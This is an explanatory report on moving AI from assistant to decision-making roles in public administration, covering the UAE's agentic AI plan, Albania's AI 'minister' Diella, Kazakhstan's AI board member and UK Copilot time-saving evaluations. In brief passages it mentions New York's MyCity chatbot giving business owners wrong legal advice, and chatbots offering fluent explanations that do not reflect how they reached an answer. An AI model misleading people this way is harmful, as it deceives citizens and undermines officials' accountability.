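# From AI assistant to AI decision-maker in public administration: efficiency against accountability

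## What separates an AI that assists an official from one that exercises public power?

Public administration is the part of government that applies law and policy to particular people and firms. It pays benefits, assesses taxes, issues permits and collects fines, usually in very large numbers and under detailed rules. Computers have done some of this work since at least the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) was first used mostly to help staff search files, summarise documents, draft letters or flag cases for attention. Some governments now want AI systems to decide cases and act on those decisions too. *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 post by a working group of government officials on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy.

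Unlike a shop's customer, a tenant whose claim for housing benefit fails cannot go elsewhere. The tenant depends on being able to find out why it failed, object, and have somebody review the decision. Governments want decisions to be quick and cheap, while citizens, courts and parliaments want someone to be accountable for them. How far an AI system disrupts this accountability depends first on the part it plays in the decision.

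### The basic terms

An administrative decision is an act of a public body that settles a person's right, duty or benefit, such as granting or refusing a claim. Leaflets that explain the rules and internal memos are not decisions, though they may influence them.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between permitted outcomes. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, start from Davis's broader 1969 definition, the freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". Including inaction matters for automation, because an official who never opens a file has also made a choice. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, compared the views of lawyers with those of other disciplines and found that discretion has many facets. An official may have wide discretion in law but almost none in practice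 when the workload is heavy.

Delegation is the transfer of a legal decision-making power from its holder to someone else. A statute may give a minister or an agency head the power over benefits, while thousands of officials use it on that person's behalf.

Efficiency means the time and money it takes to reach decisions of a given quality, including what is spent by citizens and on appeals. An agency that halves its handling time but doubles its wrong refusals has moved work from its own staff to tenants, advice centres and tribunals, and may have gained nothing overall. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

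### One housing-benefit claim, five steps

Suppose a housing benefit scheme pays tenants whose income averages less than 1,500 a month over three months, and allows the official to disregard an exceptional payment. A cleaner who normally earns 1,400 a month applies. In one of the three months, her employer also paid her 600 in overdue wages, which raised her average to 1,600. She qualifies only if the official disregards the back pay.

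An AI system can have five levels of power over this claim. From lowest to highest, it can find information and draft text, recommend a decision, decide subject to a veto, decide and carry out the decision, or set the rules or priorities. Here, "decide" means that the system's output settles the outcome, whether or not the system understands or intends anything.

When a system finds and drafts, it collects the payslips, summarises them and prepares a letter with the result left blank. The official reads the file, asks about the 600 and makes the decision, which could go either way. But he still depends on the summary. If it gives the three-month total and omits the employer's note about overdue wages, he may never ask about the 600.

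A system that recommends shows an official "refuse: income above limit", and nothing happens until he accepts or changes the recommendation. Engineers call this a human in the loop. The official can still grant the claim, but only if he has time to open the payslips, knows enough to recognise that the extra income is back pay, and does not fear having to explain why he disagreed with the machine.

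Giving the official only a veto reverses the default. The system marks the claim as refused, and the refusal goes out on Friday unless he stops it. To do that, he has to pick this claim out of the week's list and act in time. If he is ill that week, the cleaner still receives her refusal, whereas if the system only made a recommendation, his absence would delay the decision.

When the system both makes and carries out the decision, it sends the tenant a refusal within seconds and closes the file. No official sees her case, so none can decide it differently. If she objects, a reviewer or a tribunal can reverse the refusal. Only the people who specified how the software treats a one-off payment could have prevented it, and they made that choice months earlier for all tenants at once.

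Setting rules or priorities is a different kind of power. The system might use spending forecasts to set a rule that back pay always counts as income, or rank claims so that people with irregular hours go to the fraud team first. An official may then handle the cleaner's claim from beginning to end and sign the letter himself, yet have no room to grant it. Only the minister or manager who let the system's rule take effect could have decided otherwise.

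An AI is in an assistant role when it finds information, drafts or recommends, and a named official decides. It is in an executive role when its output takes effect unless someone intervenes, or when it sets the rules and priorities that others apply. A practical test is whether the output takes effect if every official does nothing.

### How the ladder compares with the levels of automation

In engineering, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978 for dividing work between people and machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed it into a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists the levels in order. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It then offers all the options (2), narrows them to a few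 (3), suggests one (4), carries out that suggestion if the human approves (5), or allows the human a limited time to veto it (6). From level 7 the computer acts by itself. It always informs the human at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human and tells them nothing.

| Step | Role | Nearest level of automation | If no official acts |
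|---|---|---|---|
| Find and draft | Assistant | 1, for the choice itself | No decision |
| Recommend | Assistant | 2 to 5 | No decision |
| Decide subject to a veto | Executive | 6 | The output takes effect after the deadline |
| Decide and carry out | Executive | 7 to 10 | The output takes effect at once |
| Set the rules or priorities | Executive | None | The rule shapes every later case |

The ladder puts levels 7 to 10 of the engineering scale on one step because they all leave the official equally powerless over the individual case. But these levels differ in whether the computer informs the official, which matters a good deal in government. The scale also has only two parties, the human and the computer, while an administrative decision has a third, the citizen. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that entitlement in the Dutch child benefit scheme changes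 automatically when a child turns 6 or 12, and that parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. That resembles level 8, with the parent in the official's place. The scale has no level for a system that writes the rules for other people's decisions.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also split a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, a distinction the ladder leaves out. An office might let software calculate a claimant's income but leave the decision entirely to the official. If the scheme had no exception for unusual payments, the calculation would determine the result and the official would only record it.

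*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also criticises the ten levels for placing automation and human control on a single scale, as if more of one always meant less of the other. It treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. The criticism applies to the ladder as well. A fully automatic refusal that a tenant can reverse with one phone call may leave people more control than a recommendation that an overloaded official has twenty seconds to check. The ladder records who can decide otherwise and at what point, but it does not measure how dangerous a system is.

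### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority belongs to the person or body whose name is on the decision, and effective authority to whoever's judgement determined the outcome. Different people held the two long before computers. Chang and Brewer (2022) note that senior officials may hold more formal authority while front-line staff are more likely to affect citizens' lives. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such staff "street-level bureaucrats" in 1980 and argued that their daily choices in effect become the policy.

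*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the best-known account of how computers changed those choices. One of its two cases is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. At least once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

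The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one part of the work forced the office to standardise the parts that came before it, and officials' room for judgement shrank with each round. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They still formally assessed each application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". On the ladder, this is a recommendation with a human in the loop, although the officials had lost most of their effective authority and kept only the formal authority. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

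Traffic fines, their other case, followed in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. The law and the organisation no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

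Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a shift from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. The key staff are case managers in a street-level agency, production managers in a screen-level one, and system designers in a system-level one, where nobody handles routine cases. The paper's central claim is that discretion moves to the designers. When a statute uses a term such as "income" or "travel expenses", someone has to turn it into a formula. The student grant agency's designers did so for travel expenses, and the administrative court rejected their reading of the law. In the cleaner's case, the equivalent choice is whether to include a box for exceptional payments on the form. Without one, the question of her back pay never comes up, so nobody has to refuse to consider it.

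The change had benefits. Officials' prejudices no longer affect cases the system handles alone, and Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Partial automation can therefore produce worse results than full automation, at least for rule-bound decisions of this type.

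The thesis has limits, some of them stated in the paper. It concerns large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and it rests mainly on two Dutch examples. Law in if/then form converts easily into code, but law that requires an official to weigh competing interests does not. The change is also more likely where operations are large, centrally controlled and run by managers intent on efficiency. Teaching, nursing and most police work lack several of these conditions.

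Others doubt that discretion moves. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that front-line staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation, which the computer records concealed. An official who cannot overrule the system can still choose what to type into it, and might enter the cleaner's back pay under the months in which she earned it. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation. They say it narrows choice in routine work and can widen it in complex cases, where staff gain time and better information. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the original thesis is strongest where cases never reach a person, while the objections come mostly from work in which somebody still enters the facts or interprets an alert.

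Fully automatic cases had become common by the time Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled only the cases the software set aside, so the software also determined which cases received human judgement. The agencies had also linked their systems. The tax authority's figure for a person's income went into a national database, which other bodies used to decide means-tested support. An error in that figure could lead an office that had no part in calculating it to reject a claim.

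Legal authority stayed with ministers and top managers. Zouridis and colleagues point out that engineers and data scientists work under these officials' formal powers and need their approval for each new application. This delegation is unusual because a minister who approves the software approves a method for making a great many future decisions, often without being able to follow it. At the Dutch agency for traffic fines, a small group of developers steered much of the software's development even though they had no formal power to decide anything.

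### The two senses of "executive"

"Executive" can refer to deciding individual cases under existing rules, as a benefits office or tax inspectorate does. It can also refer to directing policy, as ministers, cabinets and agency heads do when they set rules, budgets and priorities. When the United Arab Emirates calls AI an "executive partner", it could mean either.

Different institutions check the application of rules and the drafting of them. If software wrongly refuses the cleaner's claim, she can appeal, and a tribunal can examine her payslips. But if the software counts back pay as income for everyone, her appeal may correct her own case without changing the rule. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the designers' choices are mainly a problem of political control, because designers draft rules more than they apply them. They propose that parliament review the translation of law into code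 and that agencies publish their decision trees.

A system can have power over individual cases without having power over policy, and the reverse is also possible. An automatic speeding-fine system decides thousands of cases, but people set the scale of fines. A model that ranks neighbourhoods for inspection directs the work of every inspector without deciding any individual case. A system can also assist with policy by drafting or recommending a rule that a minister then adopts or rejects.

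### Fixed rules, predictive models, chatbots and agents

The ladder classifies systems by the part they play, not by how they work. Zouridis and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jon Bing's description of Norway's housing aid, where a legal decision was fully automated in a conventional computer system that nobody would call artificial intelligence. Role and technology need separate treatment because that very simple system stood high on the ladder, while an advanced language model that only drafts letters stands at the bottom.

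*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what their construction allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Its five types are hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. For most purposes, four are enough, with glass-box and black-box systems grouped together as predictive models. Chatbots are the familiar form of the general-purpose type.

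Fixed-rule software follows instructions that people wrote. Benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California are examples, and Rystrøm and colleagues attribute their typical failures to wrongly coded rules and to policy that changed when it was turned into code. A lawyer can in principle compare each rule with the statute, but this may be impossible in old systems. In the two Dutch schemes for child benefit and income tax, even computer specialists could not isolate the decision rules from the process around them.

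Predictive models derive their rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a glass box, meaning its statistical method is simple enough for auditors to read the weight of each factor. A deep neural network is a black box, meaning even experts cannot usefully inspect its learned logic, so auditors have to test it from outside by varying the inputs and watching the results. Both kinds of model can reproduce past inequalities from their training data.

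Chatbots run on large language models, which an outside company has usually trained on text for no particular task. An agency can adopt a chatbot without specialist engineers, but it doesn't control the training or the data. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Unlike a printed decision tree, a chatbot can also give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

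Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other software, with little supervision. According to the OECD working group, a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. An agent on the cleaner's claim might fetch her tax record, write to her landlord, calculate the benefit and close the file. A mistake could occur at any of these steps and carry over into the others, so checking the final letter is a weak safeguard. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that agencies need to monitor such systems while they run.

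For these reasons, a finding about one kind of system may not hold for another. The Dutch finding that full computer support improved legal quality comes from expert systems that apply explicit rules, so it is weak evidence about a language model that interprets a statute afresh each time. Objections to the opacity of neural networks do not automatically apply to a benefits calculator. Knowing which step a system performs is also not enough, because a system that "recommends" may produce a single risk score or three persuasive paragraphs, and an official has different means of checking each. A system can also change from one kind to another. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a chatbot with hand-coded rules, and its developers are rebuilding it around a language model that can query government databases. In the long term, they want it to coordinate other agencies' AI agents. A study of the original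 chatbot would be poor evidence about the new Bürokratt.

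## How far have governments moved AI into executive roles?

Software already performs executive roles, as in the Dutch systems for traffic fines, child benefit and income tax. Governments now plan to give such roles to agentic AI, and one has given a chatbot a minister's title. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have made the most prominent announcements, and both describe their systems in terms that suggest the machines make decisions. As of late November 2026, however, there was little public evidence that any of these newer systems decided a person's case without an official.

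### The UAE's two-year plan

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said AI models could already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He called AI the government's "executive partner", which would support decisions, improve services, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time.

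These phrases cover almost the whole ladder. A system that supports decisions is an assistant, while one that runs a series of actions without human intervention makes decisions and carries them out. A system that evaluates results and then changes the procedure would be setting rules for later cases, which is the top step. The English versions of the statement also differ. In the Dubai Media Office text, AI will "support decisions", while Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Sheikh Mohammed as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The wording alone does not establish which role the government has in mind.

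The 50% figure is equally unclear. In April the government applied it to sectors, services and operations, in May to services and operations, and in November to operations, services and procedures. The government did not explain in any of these announcements how to count them. Suppose a permit takes ten steps and an agent performs one of them, checking that the form is complete. The whole permit might qualify as agentic if services are counted, but only a tenth of it would if procedures are counted.

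Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the UAE government's 50% target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If he is right, the government could reach its target without giving AI an executive role in any administrative decision. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC said that the UAE largely had the computing capacity it needed, and that redesigning workflows and policies would be the hardest part and take several years.

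Under the plan, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies for two years on their ability to adopt agentic AI, their speed in implementing the new standards and their mastery of the tools. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and a taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, carries it out.

In May the Cabinet told each ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head. The state news agency WAM (2026) reported on 18 May that these teams would convert at least half of federal services and operations and set the targets and indicators for assessing the change. Ministers whom the government judges on speed therefore lead the teams that help choose how to measure progress. The government has also promised continuous assessment of performance and impact, but its announced criteria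 for ministers do not include wrong refusals or successful appeals. A minister in a hurry could add agents to simple services, which would do little harm, or drop a slow approval step.

### What the first agents do

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, two days after that Cabinet meeting. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, listed their tasks, most of which fall well short of autonomous decision-making.

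| Agent | Published task | Nearest step on the ladder | What would make its role executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Gives service staff quick access to information | Find and draft | Settling requests without staff |
| Procurement | Supports purchasing teams in sourcing and workflow | Find and draft, perhaps recommend | Excluding a supplier unless an official objects |
| Tax auditing | Improves the verification and review of data | Unclear | Choosing whom inspectors audit, or issuing a tax bill |
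| Technical support | Manages IT services and assists technical teams | Possibly decide and carry out, for computer faults | Closing a citizen's account |

Staff use the customer service and procurement agents. The technical support agent may well act by itself, but restarting a server is not an administrative decision, so even a highly autonomous agent may exercise no public power.

The tax agent matters most to the public, and its description is the least clear. "Data verification and review" could mean that the agent assists inspectors or that it sets their priorities. Suppose it finds that a firm's declared sales do not match its invoices. If an inspector reads both records and decides whether to open an audit, the agent is an assistant. If the agent ranks all firms and inspectors must work down its list, it sets priorities, even though a person conducts every audit and signs every result.

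The Cabinet also approved a list of services for the first phase, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It launched a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners. The plan is broad, but in these decisions the Cabinet did not specify what power an agent would have within any service.

WAM (2026) reported on 9 September that the first phase of the two-year programme had concentrated on building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities. Ministries and agencies had submitted projects for the government to launch in the next phase, so most of the planned agents were still proposals after almost five months.

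Sheikh Mansour told the same meeting that the government would use agentic AI to develop services and "to shape policies and decisions". The UAE has also introduced an AI adviser to its Cabinet.

### The November strategy and its targets

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the programme and launched FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents inside government infrastructure. Two days later the government named the first 17 technology partners to join the platform, as Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported. The strategy repeats the 50% goal and the training of 80,000 employees. According to WAM (2026), it adds three numerical targets:

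- to run at least 90% of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure;
- to cut the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies by at least 50%;
- to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%.

The last target makes sense only under some readings. If an office now gets 80% of its decisions right, raising that figure by 90% would give an impossible 152%. The target might instead mean removing 90% of the errors, which would raise the office's accuracy from 80% to 98%. Nobody outside the government could confirm that improvement without a starting error rate and a method for finding errors, and WAM's account of the strategy includes neither.

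The time target has a similar gap, because the result depends on whether the count stops at the first decision or includes any appeal.

The target for secure infrastructure covers where the systems run and who can access them. It is relevant to protecting personal data, but a well-protected agent can still refuse a valid claim. There is no published target for the share of decisions that agents should take without an official, although this autonomy is the most distinctive part of the April announcement.

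The strategy's most visible product will be Mira, which the government calls a concierge agent. From March 2027, people are to use it to ask for government services in their own language and words, and the Cabinet has instructed all federal bodies to connect their services to it. Mira would be an assistant if it only found the right service and filled in the form. But a person may not be able to tell where Mira's work ends. If Mira passes an application to another agent that refuses it, that agent holds the executive power, even though the applicant has dealt only with Mira.

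Two data policies that the Cabinet approved in April make such chains easier to build. One defines digital records as the official source of core data about government services. The other has agencies collect information once and share it. An agent could therefore complete a case without asking the applicant for papers. This would save a good deal of effort, but the agent would depend on the shared record. As with the shared Dutch income figure, one wrong entry could affect several services before the applicant learned of it.

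### What the UAE has not explained about appeals and oversight

The UAE's announcements give some detail on security, data sharing, training and procurement. They give none on the following points:

- which decisions an agent may take alone;
- whether an official must approve a refusal;
- whether the applicant will learn that an agent handled the case;
- who will hear an objection.

In May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care, which is to cover legal liability and patients' rights. The announcements include no equivalent for taxes, permits or benefits. Existing complaint procedures and courts may well cover an AI agent's decision as they do an official's, and officials may be working on internal rules, but an applicant cannot know this without published rules.

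At its November meeting the Cabinet also reviewed the Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme, which has issued more than 75,000 housing support decisions, worth over AED 54 billion, since 1999. These administrative decisions have large consequences for families, and the government has not said whether AI agents will make them. Ranjan recommended that governments sort decisions into those that a system can take alone, those that need human review and those that people must lead. Publishing such a list would resolve most of the questions about the UAE's AI programme, including how much of the 50% is executive.

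### Albania makes a chatbot a minister

Albania gave an existing assistant, Diella, a new title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* gives the government's own figures of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal.

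Answering questions about a portal belongs on the lowest step of the ladder. The sealed documents come closer to official action, but the figures do not show what kinds of documents they were. Providing a copy of a record that the citizen is entitled to receive involves no choice, so it is little evidence of whether a system could judge competing bids.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system, would become minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a note by the international law firm Akin, summarised the task as "independently and objectively assessing each submission". Rama promised tenders that would be "100% free of corruption". The Austrian outlet Kosmo reported that he also argued Diella could not favour relatives because it had no cousins.

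In assessing bids, Diella has an assistant role if a committee considers its scores and then chooses the winner, but an executive role if the highest score wins automatically. Rama's language suggested an executive role, but McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reported that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone.

Albania's AI-generated minister addressed parliament for three minutes on 18 September, appearing on two large screens. The avatar said it was "not here to replace people but to help them", a more modest role than its title implies. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reported that the Cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote.

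### Diella's work in procurement after a year

Almost a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development". According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, she said that those in charge had barely finished drafting the technical specifications. Developers normally need these specifications, which set out what the software has to do, before they can build a system, so Diella is unlikely to have been judging tenders.

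The one contrary report comes from the news site Charter97, which wrote that experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations had concluded in a December 2025 analysis that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kashta's later statement. Her account of whether a working system exists deserves more weight, because her agency is responsible for public procurement and she had little reason to understate the progress of a project that the prime minister had promoted around the world.

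Other reports also place Diella's procurement work in the future. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) cited Rama as saying that Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but it had not fully explained how tender oversight would work. *Warum Albaniens virtuelle Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein ist* (von Rechenberg) reports that Tomi Kallashi, an IT expert in Tirana, complained to the German broadcaster ZDF that the government had not disclosed how it trained the system or what it planned next.

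In November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, which the Albanian site 24 Ore covered in *Më pak burokraci*. Presenting a reform is a spokesperson's work, so it does not correspond to any level on the ladder.

The change of title did have one concrete consequence: Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, sued the government. She says that she agreed to appear as a virtual assistant but never as a minister. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that she was seeking €1 million in damages. The government rejects her claim. The dispute arose because the government treated assistant and minister as two uses of one product, but Bisha considered them quite different.

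### The investigation of Diella's developer

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime acted against a group suspected of rigging AKSHI's tenders. A court imposed measures on eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director, according to the Albanian news site Politiko. Prosecutors allege that the group used violence and hostage-taking to force out competitors. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

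The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, examined the case in the summer of 2026, and IntelliNews summarised its findings. Prosecutors had charged the two managers with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. By mid-August they had not indicted any of the accused, and the investigation continued. The allegations remain unproven. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for irregularities.

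The case nevertheless weakens Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who write a program's specification, choose its data and control access to it still have relatives. In reporting carried by Tirana Times, BIRN also found that companies with AKSHI contracts had made unusually high profits. AKSHI answers directly to the prime minister and buys a great deal through tenders. If Diella evaluates bids across government, AKSHI, as its operator, could be running the system that judges AKSHI's own contracts. Denisa Kele, who teaches IT at the University of New York in Tirana, warned that an AI minister in such hands could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse.

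Bovens and Zouridis described this shift of discretion from officials to system designers, and here somebody may have a financial reason to exploit it. A biased committee member can influence the tenders that come before that committee, but someone who can alter the scoring formula could influence all tenders, and losing bidders might find this harder to notice. This is a risk of the planned system, and so far nobody has shown that it has happened.

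### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees of September 2025 that made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The members argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure. They also argued that only real people could hold government office, because an algorithm cannot answer to citizens.

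The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The main grounds were procedural, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The provisions addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it reviews legislation. The members also had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

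Diella's appointment therefore remains in force, as the broadcaster Tv Klan noted in *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026). But the court did not confirm that the appointment is constitutional, as ATV stressed in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*.

The court found nothing in the decrees that made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, a tool for processing procurement data more quickly. This description places Diella in the assistant role on the ladder. However, it concerns only Diella's legal status and does not establish how much authority its scores would have in practice over a busy procurement committee.

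According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the judges also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that belongs to a public body under the constitution and the law. They called for a clear legal basis and human oversight, and they placed responsibility for anything done through AI on the body or official who holds the legal power. They wanted institutions to be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data, which is a sensible precaution given the investigation of AKSHI. On this reasoning, Diella's title does not entitle it to award a contract, and a public body would still have to make the award and answer for it.

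One judge supported the result but thought that the individual character of the provisions was enough to decide the case, and that the majority should not have examined questions the applicants had not raised. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report on the news site Lajmi. A later case about an actual tender could test the principles more directly, since it would involve a decision that had harmed a bidder.

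### A vote on a Kazakh board

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the state's shares in major national companies, introduced an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board of directors.

This arrangement does not fit exactly anywhere on the ladder. Unlike a recommendation, a vote counts as soon as the member casts it. But one vote decides a question only when the other directors are almost evenly divided, and the board normally could not pass anything if no human director voted. SKAI's formal power is therefore small. Its influence in practice could be larger if directors tend to follow its analysis, or smaller if they treat its vote as a formality.

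The board also differs from a tax or benefits office because it oversees companies and investments instead of settling individual citizens' claims. An unwise vote could cost the public a great deal of money, yet no individual could appeal against it. The state, as the fund's owner, would have to notice the mistake and hold the board to account.

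## How much time and money does AI save in public administration?

The UAE justifies AI with a target of halving the time that government operations take, and other governments make similar promises. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports that the UK wants productivity savings of £45 billion a year across its public sector, with AI tools central to the plan. The UK government has also evaluated several tools that its officials use, so its target can be compared with some results, most of which are in minutes.

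### Four measures of a saving

A saving can mean less time spent on a task, more cases closed, less money spent or better decisions. People often treat time saved as proof of the other three.

Time saved per task is the easiest saving to measure. If an AI drafts a letter about a cleaner's housing benefit in five minutes instead of twenty, the office saves fifteen minutes. But it will close more cases only if writing letters was holding them up. If the cleaner's file waits three weeks for her employer to confirm her back pay, she gets her answer fifteen minutes sooner and the backlog doesn't shrink.

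Money is harder to save than time. If thirty officials each save fifteen minutes a day, they save one full working day between them, but the office still pays thirty salaries. It saves money only if it leaves a post empty, cuts overtime or avoids hiring for a growing caseload, and if this saves more than the licences, training and checking cost. The fifteen minutes may still be valuable if officials spend them telephoning tenants, but this would improve decisions rather than reduce spending.

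Quality means that the decision is right in fact and law and that the tenant can understand the reasons. A count of closed cases can hide a fall in quality, because wrong refusals also close files. The budget can also be misleading, because if the office wrongly refuses the cleaner and she gives up, its spending falls by the amount it owed her.

### The Copilot evaluations

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. It finds information and drafts text, which puts it on the lowest step of the ladder from assistant to decision-maker. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 officials in 12 organisations during the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

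The average comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, which 7,115 people answered. Each chose a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators used the midpoint of each range but counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The figure is based on users' own estimates, without a comparison with officials who lacked Copilot. Keen users may also have been more likely to reply: only 2% of respondents had not used the tool, whereas about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The evaluators could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

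In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called the method robust and the findings "eye-opening". The findings support the narrower claim that officials liked Copilot and believed it saved them time. About 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own users more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week. About 30% of them had been chosen at random and the rest had volunteered. Just under a third kept the diary, recording each use of Copilot, the time it took and the time they thought the task would have taken without it. The department counted time spent on output that nobody used, or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, as a loss.

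This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. Drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours. The method may understate the savings a little, since it counts all time spent on new tasks as wasted, even when the result was useful. But the raw estimates are rough too. Users in the cross-government survey put the saving on drafting at 24 minutes, for the same product in the same months. The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains some of the gap.

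The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised a report more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. Eleven people are far too few to draw conclusions about Copilot, but the slides show how work can be finished faster and still be worse.

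The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either. These findings are only weak evidence against a productivity gain, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the team collected little data on it. Some users said they had moved to more strategic work, and others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk.

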